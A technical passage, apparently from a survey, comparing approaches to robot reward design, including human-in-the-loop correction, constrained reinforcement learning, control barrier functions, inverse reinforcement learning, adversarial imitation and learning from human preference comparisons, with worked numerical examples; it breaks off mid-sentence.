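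A person can shorten the search by showing the robot what success looks like. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms this way on jobs such as inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and threading a timing belt over pulleys. They considered reward shaping and decided against it because it takes a long time to design for each task and is not feasible for some of them. Their system, HIL-SERL, works in four steps:

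1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A small network learns to tell them apart and then serves as the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a hand-held controller, corrects it and lets go again.
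4. The learning algorithm draws half of each batch of data from the demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's practice, so successful behaviour is always in view. The operator steps in less often as the robot improves.

After one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks, and six on the timing belt, the robots succeeded in every test run. Policies trained to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, and only 2 per cent of the time on the timing belt. The trained robots were also 1.8 times as fast as the imitation policies. Discounting probably contributed to their speed, because it makes a late success worth less than an early one. A reward for success alone therefore favours speed without a separate term for it.

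The system does contain some handwork. Grasping tasks include a small penalty for moving the gripper, to stop the robot from opening and closing it needlessly. The success detector is a learned model that is right a little more than 95 per cent of the time, and the team sometimes had to collect extra images to correct its false positives. Luo and colleagues also advise operators against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates its performance and training can become unstable.

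The main drawback is the demand on the operator's time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL for needing somebody to watch throughout training, and describes AutoSERL, a system that intervenes automatically. Its designers studied when operators step in, for example when the arm is about to hit an obstacle or get stuck, and built the system's interventions around those situations.

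Interventions also make a run's final success or failure harder to interpret. Suppose a robot drops a plug, the operator picks it up, and the robot then inserts it. The run counts as a success even though the robot made a mistake partway through. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that existing methods give credit to the wrong actions because they treat all the steps of such a run alike. *Res-HIL* (2026) keeps a policy learned from demonstrations fixed, trains a second network to make small corrections to it, and shapes the reward according to when the operator took over. This is a return to reward shaping, but the shaping comes from a person's reaction to the robot instead of a formula written beforehand.

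Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applies a related idea to a large general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, which combines demonstrations of many tasks with the robot's own attempts and human corrections. RECAP also trains a value function, a network that estimates from the current situation how well the rest of the run will go. With these estimates, it can use a single result at the end of a run to label every action in it. An action is labelled good if it turned out sufficiently better than the value function had estimated, and bad otherwise. The policy trains with this label as an additional input, so engineers can set the input to "good" when the robot is working.

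### Keeping heuristics under a condition

Lee and colleagues look for a compromise in which the robot uses heuristics only as long as they help with the task. Their algorithm, HEPO, trains two policies side by side. One of them, π_H, simply maximises the heuristic reward. The other, π, solves this problem:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the return on the task reward and H is the return on the heuristic reward. The algorithm enforces the condition by adjusting a number α during training. The policy π receives the heuristic reward plus (1 + α) times the task reward, and α rises whenever π does worse at the task than π_H and falls whenever it does better. If the heuristics start to pull the robot away from the task, α rises until the task reward outweighs them. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no more simulated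 experience than ordinary training.

On the 29 benchmark tasks, a HEPO policy had a 62 per cent chance of beating a policy trained only on the heuristics. Adding the task and heuristic rewards with a fixed weight did slightly worse than the heuristics alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. The shaping result seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' results, but their humanoid also received a dense reward for speed, while many of the tasks here gave only a 0 or 1 for success. Potentials may help guide a robot that can already learn from its task reward, but not be enough to get it started.

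The researchers also ran a study with twelve graduate students with varying experience in robotics and machine learning. Each student wrote a heuristic reward for a simulated arm that had to open a cabinet, trained a policy, watched the videos and revised the reward, all within a short time. Some of the results were poor. Two students got the sign of the distance term wrong, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A third student set the penalty on the arm's actions to 1, where the benchmark's designers had used 7.5.

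The researchers then trained policies on all twelve rewards, with HEPO and with the standard algorithm. HEPO did significantly better on nine of them. On a scale where 1 is the performance with the benchmark's own carefully tuned reward, HEPO's typical score was 0.94, compared with 0.44 for the standard algorithm. This is good evidence that an engineer who can measure success doesn't need to get the heuristics exactly right, although it comes from only one task.

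The condition protects the robot less when the heuristics are very bad. If π_H never opens the cabinet, then J(π_H) is zero and any policy satisfies the condition, including one that the faulty heuristic still leads away from the task. Lee and colleagues also note that they have no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy.

### Limits in place of penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning takes requirements that are neither results nor hints, such as a cap on how hard a care robot's arm may press, and writes them into the problem as limits:

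maximise J(π), subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, and so on

Each C is the expected amount of something undesirable, such as contact force, and each d is the most that the designer will accept. The usual method of solving this problem turns every limit into a penalty whose weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, changes during training. The robot trains on its reward minus λ times the cost. From time to time the algorithm measures the cost and updates the weight:

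new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

Suppose the designer limits the arm to an average force of 5 newtons, the step size η is 0.1, and the penalty weight λ, which training adjusts, is currently 0.2. If the arm presses with an average of 8 newtons, the new weight is 0.2 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.5, and pressing hard is penalized more heavily. If the next policy averages 4 newtons, the weight drops to 0.5 + 0.1 × (4 − 5) = 0.4. If the robot keeps within the limit even without a penalty, the weight falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

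A limit on an average can still allow brief, dangerous extremes, however. If the arm presses with 3,000 newtons during one step in a thousand and touches nothing the rest of the time, its average force is 3 newtons, which is within the limit. For dangers of this kind, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, limit how often something happens. They score each step 1 if the robot leaves the permitted range and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of steps with a violation. They wanted no violations, but found that too hard for a policy that acts partly at random during training. They set the limit at 2.5 per cent for joint angles, speeds and torques, for contact between the ground and anything but the feet, and for the height and tilt of the body.

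Their work showed early on that limits could replace most of a walking reward. They kept three reward terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, and expressed everything else as 11 constraints. They trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, changing only the weight of the torque reward and some of the limits between robots. Two of the robots then walked outdoors over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. During about 25 minutes of recorded walking, one of them exceeded its joint angle limits 0.7 per cent of the time and its torque limits 0.2 per cent of the time, well within the 2.5 per cent allowed.

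Because multipliers often make training unstable, Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier instead. It adds log(d − C) / t to the objective, where t is a constant that the designer sets. The effective weight on the cost is then 1 / (t × (d − C)), which is small when the robot is far inside the limit and doubles each time the remaining margin halves.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero, so their robot learned only from constraints, each weighted by a multiplier. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from arbitrary poses. By the end of a run, each leg joint had to be within a thousandth of a radian or a thousandth of a metre of its target, and the body had to be level. The robot also had to avoid falling, avoid hitting the floor with its body, and keep its hip joints below 2 radians per second.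 The multiplier for the constraint against falling settled early in training. The one for a level body grew until the robot had learned to stay level and then shrank, which gave more influence to the constraints that were still hard to meet.

For comparison, the researchers trained policies on five hand-written rewards. None brought the robot to its upright pose, but a policy trained on only the limits for final pose and falling did. On the real robot they used a different policy, trained on all five kinds of constraint, and the robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried. The comparison does not rule out hand tuning, because each of the five rewards had just two terms and an engineer would normally keep adding more. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that some other reward might work.

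The trained robot also did not fully meet all of its limits. In tests with all five kinds of constraint, its body touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time, where the limit was zero. If the robot can approach a target but not quite reach it, the multiplier keeps growing, so the target acts much like a reward for getting closer. Limits alone cannot express a task such as walking as fast as possible, because they provide no training signal for further improvement once the robot has satisfied them all. Ishihara and colleagues recommend combining limits with a reward for such tasks.

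### Limits at every step

Multipliers and logarithmic barriers control averages over many runs and promise nothing about any particular step. Control engineers have a stricter tool, the control barrier function. The designer writes a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. At every moment the robot must then satisfy:

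rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If k is 1 per second, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot 20 centimetres away at only 0.2 metres per second. The robot has to slow down as it gets closer and never touches the obstacle. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest action that meets the condition.

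A filter needs accurate measurements and computing time on the robot, and humanoids are short of both. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use the filter only in training and penalize the policy whenever it proposes an action that the filter has to correct. They tested the combination on 1,000 random simulated courses in which a simple robot had to reach a goal among obstacles.

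| What training included | Success with the filter still running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone never had to learn to avoid obstacles, and it did badly once the filter was removed. Most of the success without a filter came from the penalty. Training with both raised the success rate by less than one percentage point over the penalty alone, and by about four points (from 87.6 to 91.7 per cent) when the researchers disturbed the robot's movements. Adding the filter also made training faster and prevented collisions during training. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the combined method produced a policy that steered around obstacles even when the operator's command would have driven the robot into them. The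 robot also climbed 30-centimetre steps that it could not climb using a policy trained without the method.

These results only partly support the case for limits. The mathematical guarantee applies while the filter is running, and without the filter about one in fourteen courses ended in failure. The penalty is also an ordinary reward term with a weight chosen by hand. In the obstacle test, Yang and colleagues set that weight to 100, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

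### From objectives to reward terms

The maxim to reward results leaves open which results to measure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for non-experts. The designer first lists everything the robot should do and asks why each item matters. A list for a self-driving car might include avoiding traffic and avoiding construction sites, which both matter because they save time. Saving time is then the fundamental objective, and avoiding traffic drops off the list because it is only a means. Asking the same question replaces "avoid tolls" with "keep costs down" and "drive smoothly" with "spare the passengers discomfort."

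The designer next finds a measurable outcome variable for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds or cost in dollars. This usually produces more variables than the reward needs. To narrow them down, Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if all of its direct causes are covered. For example, if hard braking were the only cause of discomfort, a sensor that measures braking could replace a survey of passengers. Given the cost of measuring each variable, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest selection that covers them all.

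The last step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the algorithm picks questions that cut the remaining range roughly in half. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether the procedure helps people write better rewards. It would at least make designers separate the results they want from the means of achieving them, which they seldom do now. For example, 13 of the 19 papers in Knox's review of published rewards for self-driving cars used shaping.

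However, the graph step could bring back the old problem. Replacing discomfort with braking bases the reward on a cause instead of the result, and this fails if the designer has missed another cause, such as swerving. One of the procedure's examples measures collisions by peak acceleration, which would barely register a car nudging a pedestrian at walking pace. Where a robot might exploit a measure, Shi and Knox recommend using several different ones, so that the robot cannot satisfy them all without doing roughly what the designer wants.

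### Who chooses the thresholds?

One objection is that this only moves the handwork elsewhere, since a person still picks every limit and outcome variable. Kim and colleagues' constraints support this objection. They required a foot clearance of 7 centimetres from most of their four-legged robots, 5 from the small ones and 15 from Atlas. They took some thresholds from logs of earlier training and set the range of Atlas's hip joints after watching videos of the robot online. One of the 11 constraints turns a heuristic about gait into a limit by prescribing the rhythm in which the feet touch the ground and allowing a mismatch of up to 25 per cent.

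Still, a limit is easier to choose than a weight. It has a unit, so an engineer can look up a motor's maximum torque in the robot's description file and check afterwards whether the robot stayed below it. No file lists the correct weight for a torque penalty, and the right value changes whenever somebody edits another reward term. When Kim and colleagues doubled the reward weight for saving torque, and in a separate test the weight for smoothness, the policies changed in the intended direction and still stayed within all 11 limits.

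Even a heuristic does less damage as a limit than as a bonus. In the made-up example of the robot that lifts its feet, a bonus of 0.2 per centimetre led to a 20-centimetre lift and ruined the walk. If the designer instead requires a lift of at least 8 centimetres, the robot gets no extra reward for lifting its feet higher, and the best gait still has a lift of 10. A mistaken requirement of 15 centimetres would reduce walking quality to 0.75, but further training would not make it worse, for the same reason.

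This defence does not cover the choice of outcome variables. Shi and Knox assume that every objective has a measurable stand-in, and suggest redefining any objective that doesn't. The assumption is reasonable for the duration of a trip or the force on a patient's arm. It is less convincing for a humanoid that should move naturally among people, because a designer may recognise the right behaviour on sight but have no variable that measures it.

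## The case for inferring rewards from demonstrations

A designer who cannot express natural movement as a variable in a reward function can still record a person moving naturally. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain such recordings. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem as finding the reward that a record of optimal behaviour maximises. Supporters claim that people can demonstrate behaviour they cannot specify in writing, and that a recovered reward carries over to new situations better than copied actions do.

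In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving to argue for inferring rewards from demonstrations. A driver has to trade off factors such as following distance, speed, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. The goal may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but no formula computes it from the positions of cars.

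Sometimes a robot lacks the sensors needed to compute a handcrafted reward. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot arm has to put a mug on a plate, with both starting in random positions. The equipment could not track the objects automatically, so the researchers could not use a dense reward based on the distance between them. They instead recorded 15 demonstrations, totaling 1,802 steps, by steering the arm with a keyboard. For a comparison method that needed a reward, a person had to label the robot's attempts during training.

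The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to output whatever action the expert took in each state. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning usually needs a lot of data because errors compound. A slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state slightly outside the recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse. Actions copied from a driver are also little use in different traffic, where a penalty for collisions would still apply. Abbeel and Ng write that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

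### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, like a hand-tuned reward, but with unknown weights. A policy's return then depends only on those weights and the policy's average for each feature. For example, an expert driving a delivery robot might average 0.8 for progress and 0.02 for bumps at each step. If progress has a weight of 1 and bumps have a weight of −10, the expert's average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If the weight on bumps is −30, it is 0.2. A robot that matches both averages gets the same reward as the expert in either case, so it can do as well as the expert by the expert's own standard even if nobody learns the weights.

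The algorithm looks for a policy with matching averages in four steps:

1. Record the expert and calculate the average of each feature, with later steps discounted.
2. Start with any policy and calculate its averages.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Train a new policy on the reward with those weights, calculate its averages and return to step 3.

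Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithm for inferring rewards from demonstrations on a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, each with its own reward. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions, because it had to learn only 64 weights. The test favoured the algorithm because its features matched the regions of the true reward exactly.

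They then built a driving simulator in which a car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic. The features were the car's lane, including off the road on either side, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method reproduced both safe and dangerous driving. In the careful style, the demonstrator and the trained car both had almost no collisions, and the inferred weight on collisions was −0.08. In a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding about 12 per cent of the time and the trained car about 13 per cent, and the weight was +0.23.

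Demonstrations can only set the weights of features on the designer's list. The list for this car did not include the distance to cars in the next lane, so the car could not have learned to leave them room, however considerately the demonstrators drove.

Researchers applied these methods to legged robots early on. In a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2009, six teams programmed the same four-legged robot, LittleDog. One team used apprenticeship learning to approximate the costs that guided its path planner, as Ha and colleagues recount, and another used learning to set its footstep costs and reduce laborious tuning. Learning made up only a small part of the teams' software.

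### Experts who are not consistent

Matching averages leaves open which policy to choose. If a driver spends half the time in the left lane, a robot could match that by staying left for the whole of every second trip or by changing lanes halfway through each one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle this by choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the averages and otherwise shows as little preference as possible. It has this form when actions have predictable results:

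P(trajectory) = exp(θ · features) / Z

Here the features are totals over the trajectory, θ is the list of weights, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and those with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The model can therefore account for an expert who sometimes makes a poor choice.

Suppose an expert can take only two paths and takes path A 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and Z cancels out of it, so:

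reward of A − reward of B = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

With more features and paths, a computer finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction of the gradient:

gradient = expert's average features − model's average features

In the example, let the only feature be 1 on path A and 0 on path B. If θ starts at 0, the model gives each path a probability of 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so θ rises. When θ reaches 1.39, the model takes path A 80 per cent of the time, as the expert does, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops. If the expert had always taken path A, θ would have kept rising until something else limited it. The fitted value also depends on how consistent the expert is. A more careless person with the same preferences would take path A less often and so appear to care less about the difference between the paths.

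Ziebart and colleagues fitted their maximum-entropy model to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 hand-chosen features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from the starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always picked the fastest route. An earlier inverse method reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning drivers' preferences, and about one percentage point came from the maximum-entropy model.

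The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. However, predicting a taxi's route does not require knowing the true reward.

### A classifier in place of the inner loop

Both algorithms must recompute the best or most likely behaviour every time the weights change. For a complicated robot, that means a full run of reinforcement learning in each round. Even with Rudin and colleagues' 20-minute runs, 30 rounds would take about 10 hours, and some problems need many more rounds. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used 1,000 rounds of maximum-entropy fitting for a task with a robot arm.

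Ho and Ermon found a way around the inner loop. They proved that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts, in the simplest case, to matching how often the expert takes each action in each state. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), pursues this match directly. A classifier D learns to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the robot. The robot then trains on a reward computed from that estimate, commonly in this form:

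reward = −ln(1 − D)

An action that the classifier gives a 10 per cent chance of being the expert's receives a reward of 0.11, and one that it gives a 90 per cent chance receives 2.30. The classifier and the policy take turns making small updates. As the robot improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences between the robot's actions and the expert's. Once there are no differences left, its best estimate is 50 per cent for every action.

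Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed less data than GAIL. The experts were policies they had trained on each benchmark's written cost function, so the experiment shows that GAIL can copy a trained policy but doesn't test how well it copies people.

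GAIL also needed about as much simulated practice as training the expert did. Roy's thesis includes an adversarial method with no separate policy-optimisation step.

### A reward for a different body

GAIL gives up one of the original advantages of inferring a reward. When the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, no reward remains on which to train another robot. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a classifier from which they could recover one:

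D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

π(a|s) is the probability that the robot's current policy takes action a in state s. Since the formula already contains that probability, the classifier only has to learn f. At the end of training D is 0.5, so exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action. If the expert takes one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the f values of the two actions are −0.22 and −1.61. The difference is 1.39, the same as for the two paths.

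Used as a reward, this f merely favours the actions that suited the expert's body and surroundings. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the same form as the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell. They can capture which moves brought the expert closer to success in its original body. The designer discards them and keeps g, which depends only on the state, as the reward. Under certain conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant.

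To test whether an inferred reward would still work on a changed body, the researchers inferred one from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and used the inferred reward to train a new policy. The ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy trained on the undamaged ant and transferred to the disabled one failed to move forward and scored −58.8.

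The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only the ant with the recovered reward could practise in its new body, although a recovered reward is what makes that practice possible. Practice alone was not enough, since another inverse method that also retrained the damaged ant scored about −44. The recovered reward still led to only about 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. Making the reward depend only on states can also lower scores in the original body, as it did for the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, whose score fell from 1,840 to 892.

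### Tracking a recording and learning a style

Many robots that train on recorded human movement use a simpler method called motion tracking. At each moment, the robot earns more reward the closer its pose is to the pose in the recording. This reward uses data but is still hand-written, because an engineer has to decide how to measure the error and how much a misplaced hand matters compared with a wrongly bent knee. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *AMP* that it is hard to find one measure that works for every skill.

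Simple tracking rewards also require the robot to stay in sync with the recording. Suppose the recorded walk repeats every second and a stumble delays the robot by half a second. The robot's left leg is now where the recording has its right leg, so normal walking earns a low reward. With many recordings, engineers often need a separate planner to choose which one the robot should follow.

Peng and colleagues replaced tracking with an adversarial motion prior, a classifier that scores how closely a movement resembles the recordings in general. They worked with simulated characters for animation, and researchers have since used the method widely on humanoid robots. The total reward has two parts:

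reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × style reward

style reward = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)² / 4)

The classifier learns to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the character's own. An output of 1 gives a style reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives no reward. Because recordings of people contain no motor commands, the classifier's input is pairs of consecutive states rather than actions. The designer still writes the task reward, which can be as simple as the speed in a given direction. The style reward replaces hand-written gait terms such as foot air time.

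Adversarial training is known to be unstable. If the classifier separates the two kinds of movement too easily, it can give every clumsy attempt almost the same score, so the robot gets no information about which was slightly better. Peng and colleagues used a squared-error loss, which partly avoids this problem. They also penalised the classifier when its output changed steeply around the recorded data, which they found crucial. They kept examples of the character's earlier movements so that the classifier would not fit only the latest ones. Training still took 30 to 140 hours per policy on 16 processor cores.

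Other methods avoid training a classifier against the policy. *RuN* (2025) describes one called generative motion priors, which trains a model to generate human-like movement and then freezes it, so its output doesn't change as the robot learns. The model supplies reference movements for the robot to follow. According to *RuN*, this gave more natural and stable movement than adversarial priors, but the robot still has to imitate the references, keep its balance and do its task at the same time.

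Motion priors are probably the strongest evidence that people can demonstrate behavior they cannot specify in a handcrafted reward. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses one because the coordination between torso, limbs and ground contacts in walking is difficult to specify fully in hand-written terms. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that the style reward made its humanoid's training much less sensitive to the weights on other reward terms, so the researchers could reuse one set of weights with little adjustment. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that a motion prior can replace complicated reward engineering.

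The demonstrations do not have to come from people. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, trained a humanoid on movements from trajectory optimisation, which computes a movement by minimising a cost function. Their classifier used physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces instead of poses. Compared with an ordinary adversarial motion prior, the strongest alternative they tested, the robot could recover 80 per cent of the time from a push 16.7 per cent stronger, took 47.9 per cent less time to recover, and followed commanded speeds with 35.4 per cent less error. The choice of demonstrations and features clearly matters a great deal. The gain in robustness also came from data that relied on a written cost function, which brings back some of the handwork that demonstrations were supposed to remove.

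### What engineers still write

Choosing the features is the most persistent part of the work done by hand. Abbeel and Ng chose 15 for their car, and Ziebart and colleagues chose 22 for their taxis. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, but a person still chooses the inputs and the size of the network. Peng and colleagues call the choice of inputs for their classifier vital. They gave the classifier the velocity of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. Anything not on that list cannot affect the style reward directly.

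A robot has different proportions and joints from a person, so engineers have to convert recorded poses into ones it can reach, which is called retargeting. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that matching pairs of consecutive states assumes the robot can make the same transitions as the expert. If the robot's ankles are too weak for a human push-off, it can never match that part of the recording. Peng and colleagues found their classifier useful despite such mismatches.

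*T-GMP* still has reward terms for following commands, for smooth and physically plausible movement, and for where the feet land, besides the style reward. The style reward also needs a weight. Suppose a robot has recordings only of slow walking and receives a command to go fast. If it obeys, it gets 1.0 for the task and 0.3 for style. If it keeps to a natural stroll, it gets 0.4 for the task and 1.0 for style. With both weights at 0.5, as Peng and colleagues set them, strolling scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. With weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, as in the walking study inspired by passive dynamics, obeying scores higher, at 0.93 to 0.46. Peng and colleagues varied the target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second for most styles but fixed it at 1 for slow ones such as a zombie walk, presumably to avoid this conflict. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid system, still uses a weighted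 sum of task and style rewards.

### Learning from someone worse than the robot

A robot that imitates an expert perfectly also copies the expert's faults. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists this as a weakness of GAIL, whose policy won't be optimal if the demonstrations aren't. This matters for robots that could be faster or steadier than the people who steer them. Luo and colleagues' robot arms, for example, worked faster than policies that only imitated.

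Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning answer that a robot can maximise the inferred reward instead of copying the expert's behaviour. The expert in the two-path example took path B a fifth of the time. If those trips were mistakes, a robot that maximises the inferred reward takes path A every time and does better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng likewise assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

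Inferring a reward from demonstrations can correct an expert's random mistakes but not their habits. If path A is better but the expert takes it only 30 per cent of the time, the inferred reward gives path B an advantage of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A robot trained on that reward takes the worse path every time, and so does worse than the expert. A separate task reward, as in adversarial motion priors, can correct the habit if the designer can measure the result. Without one, more demonstrations from the same expert only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

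## The case for learning rewards from human comparisons

In preference-based learning, people watch pairs of short clips of a robot and pick the better clip in each pair, and a computer fits a reward function to their answers. Supporters argue that judging behaviour is easier than performing or scoring it, so comparisons can teach a robot things that nobody can demonstrate or write a formula for. For example, someone who habitually takes the worse of two paths may still recognise the better one on seeing both.

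In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints and to say how much reward a motion deserves. A backflip by a one-legged robot is especially hard to demonstrate, because no person has that body. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour.

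Christiano and colleagues also found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. Even when a computer supplied exact scores, a reward fitted to those scores worked much worse on simulated robots than one fitted to comparisons. They think this is because the scale of the scores varied so much.

### From answers to a reward

Most of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players:

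P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards over clip A. If the two clips have equal sums, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the person picks A. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A's sum is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning links rewards to choices between two paths in the same way.

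A neural network, the reward model, supplies the reward for each step. Training adjusts it to minimise this loss, averaged over all the answers:

loss = −ln P(the answer that the person gave)

Suppose the network currently scores clip A 2 higher than clip B. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 and training hardly changes the network. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.12 = 2.13, and training lowers the reward for A and raises it for B. If the person calls the clips equal, training shrinks the gap towards zero.

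The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every clip doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned reward to an average of zero and a fixed spread. The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, and it may be wrong. A network can also learn to reward a feature of the preferred clips that had nothing to do with why people preferred them.

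### The training loop

The robot needs clips before anyone can compare them, and the clips that matter change as it learns. Training therefore repeats four steps:

1. The robot practises with its current policy, and the computer cuts clips of one to two seconds from its runs.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they cannot be compared. The computer discards pairs of the last kind.
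3. The computer refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. The learning algorithm trains the policy on the new reward, and the process returns to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

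Earlier researchers had used the same basic approach on systems with up to four degrees of freedom and hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to neural networks and to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. On eight simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 human answers per task nearly matched training on the benchmark's own reward. Contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the task gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds for each. Human answers ranged from half as useful as answers computed from the true reward to equally useful. On the four-legged "ant", human answers worked better than computed ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. However, each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the other results average five runs.

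The researchers first had to remove the benchmark's penalties for large torques, because a person cannot see torque in a video. Comparisons of clips therefore can't replace the terms for effort and motor wear in a typical walking reward, and an engineer would still have to write those terms or set limits. Raters can also misjudge what they do see, as when raters approved of a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

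### Choosing what to ask

One comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it matters which comparisons a person is asked to make. Sadigh and colleagues start with a large set of candidate reward functions and give each a weight. After every answer, the candidates that fit it badly lose weight. The system then constructs the pair of trajectories for which the person's next answer should remove as much of the remaining weight as possible. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward faster than asking questions that weren't chosen this way. Sadigh and colleagues also tried it with real people.

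*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in this rule. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast it should reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The rule may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that a question comparing two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Every candidate reward function gives either answer a probability of a half, so every candidate loses half its weight and the robot learns nothing.

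Their replacement is information gain:

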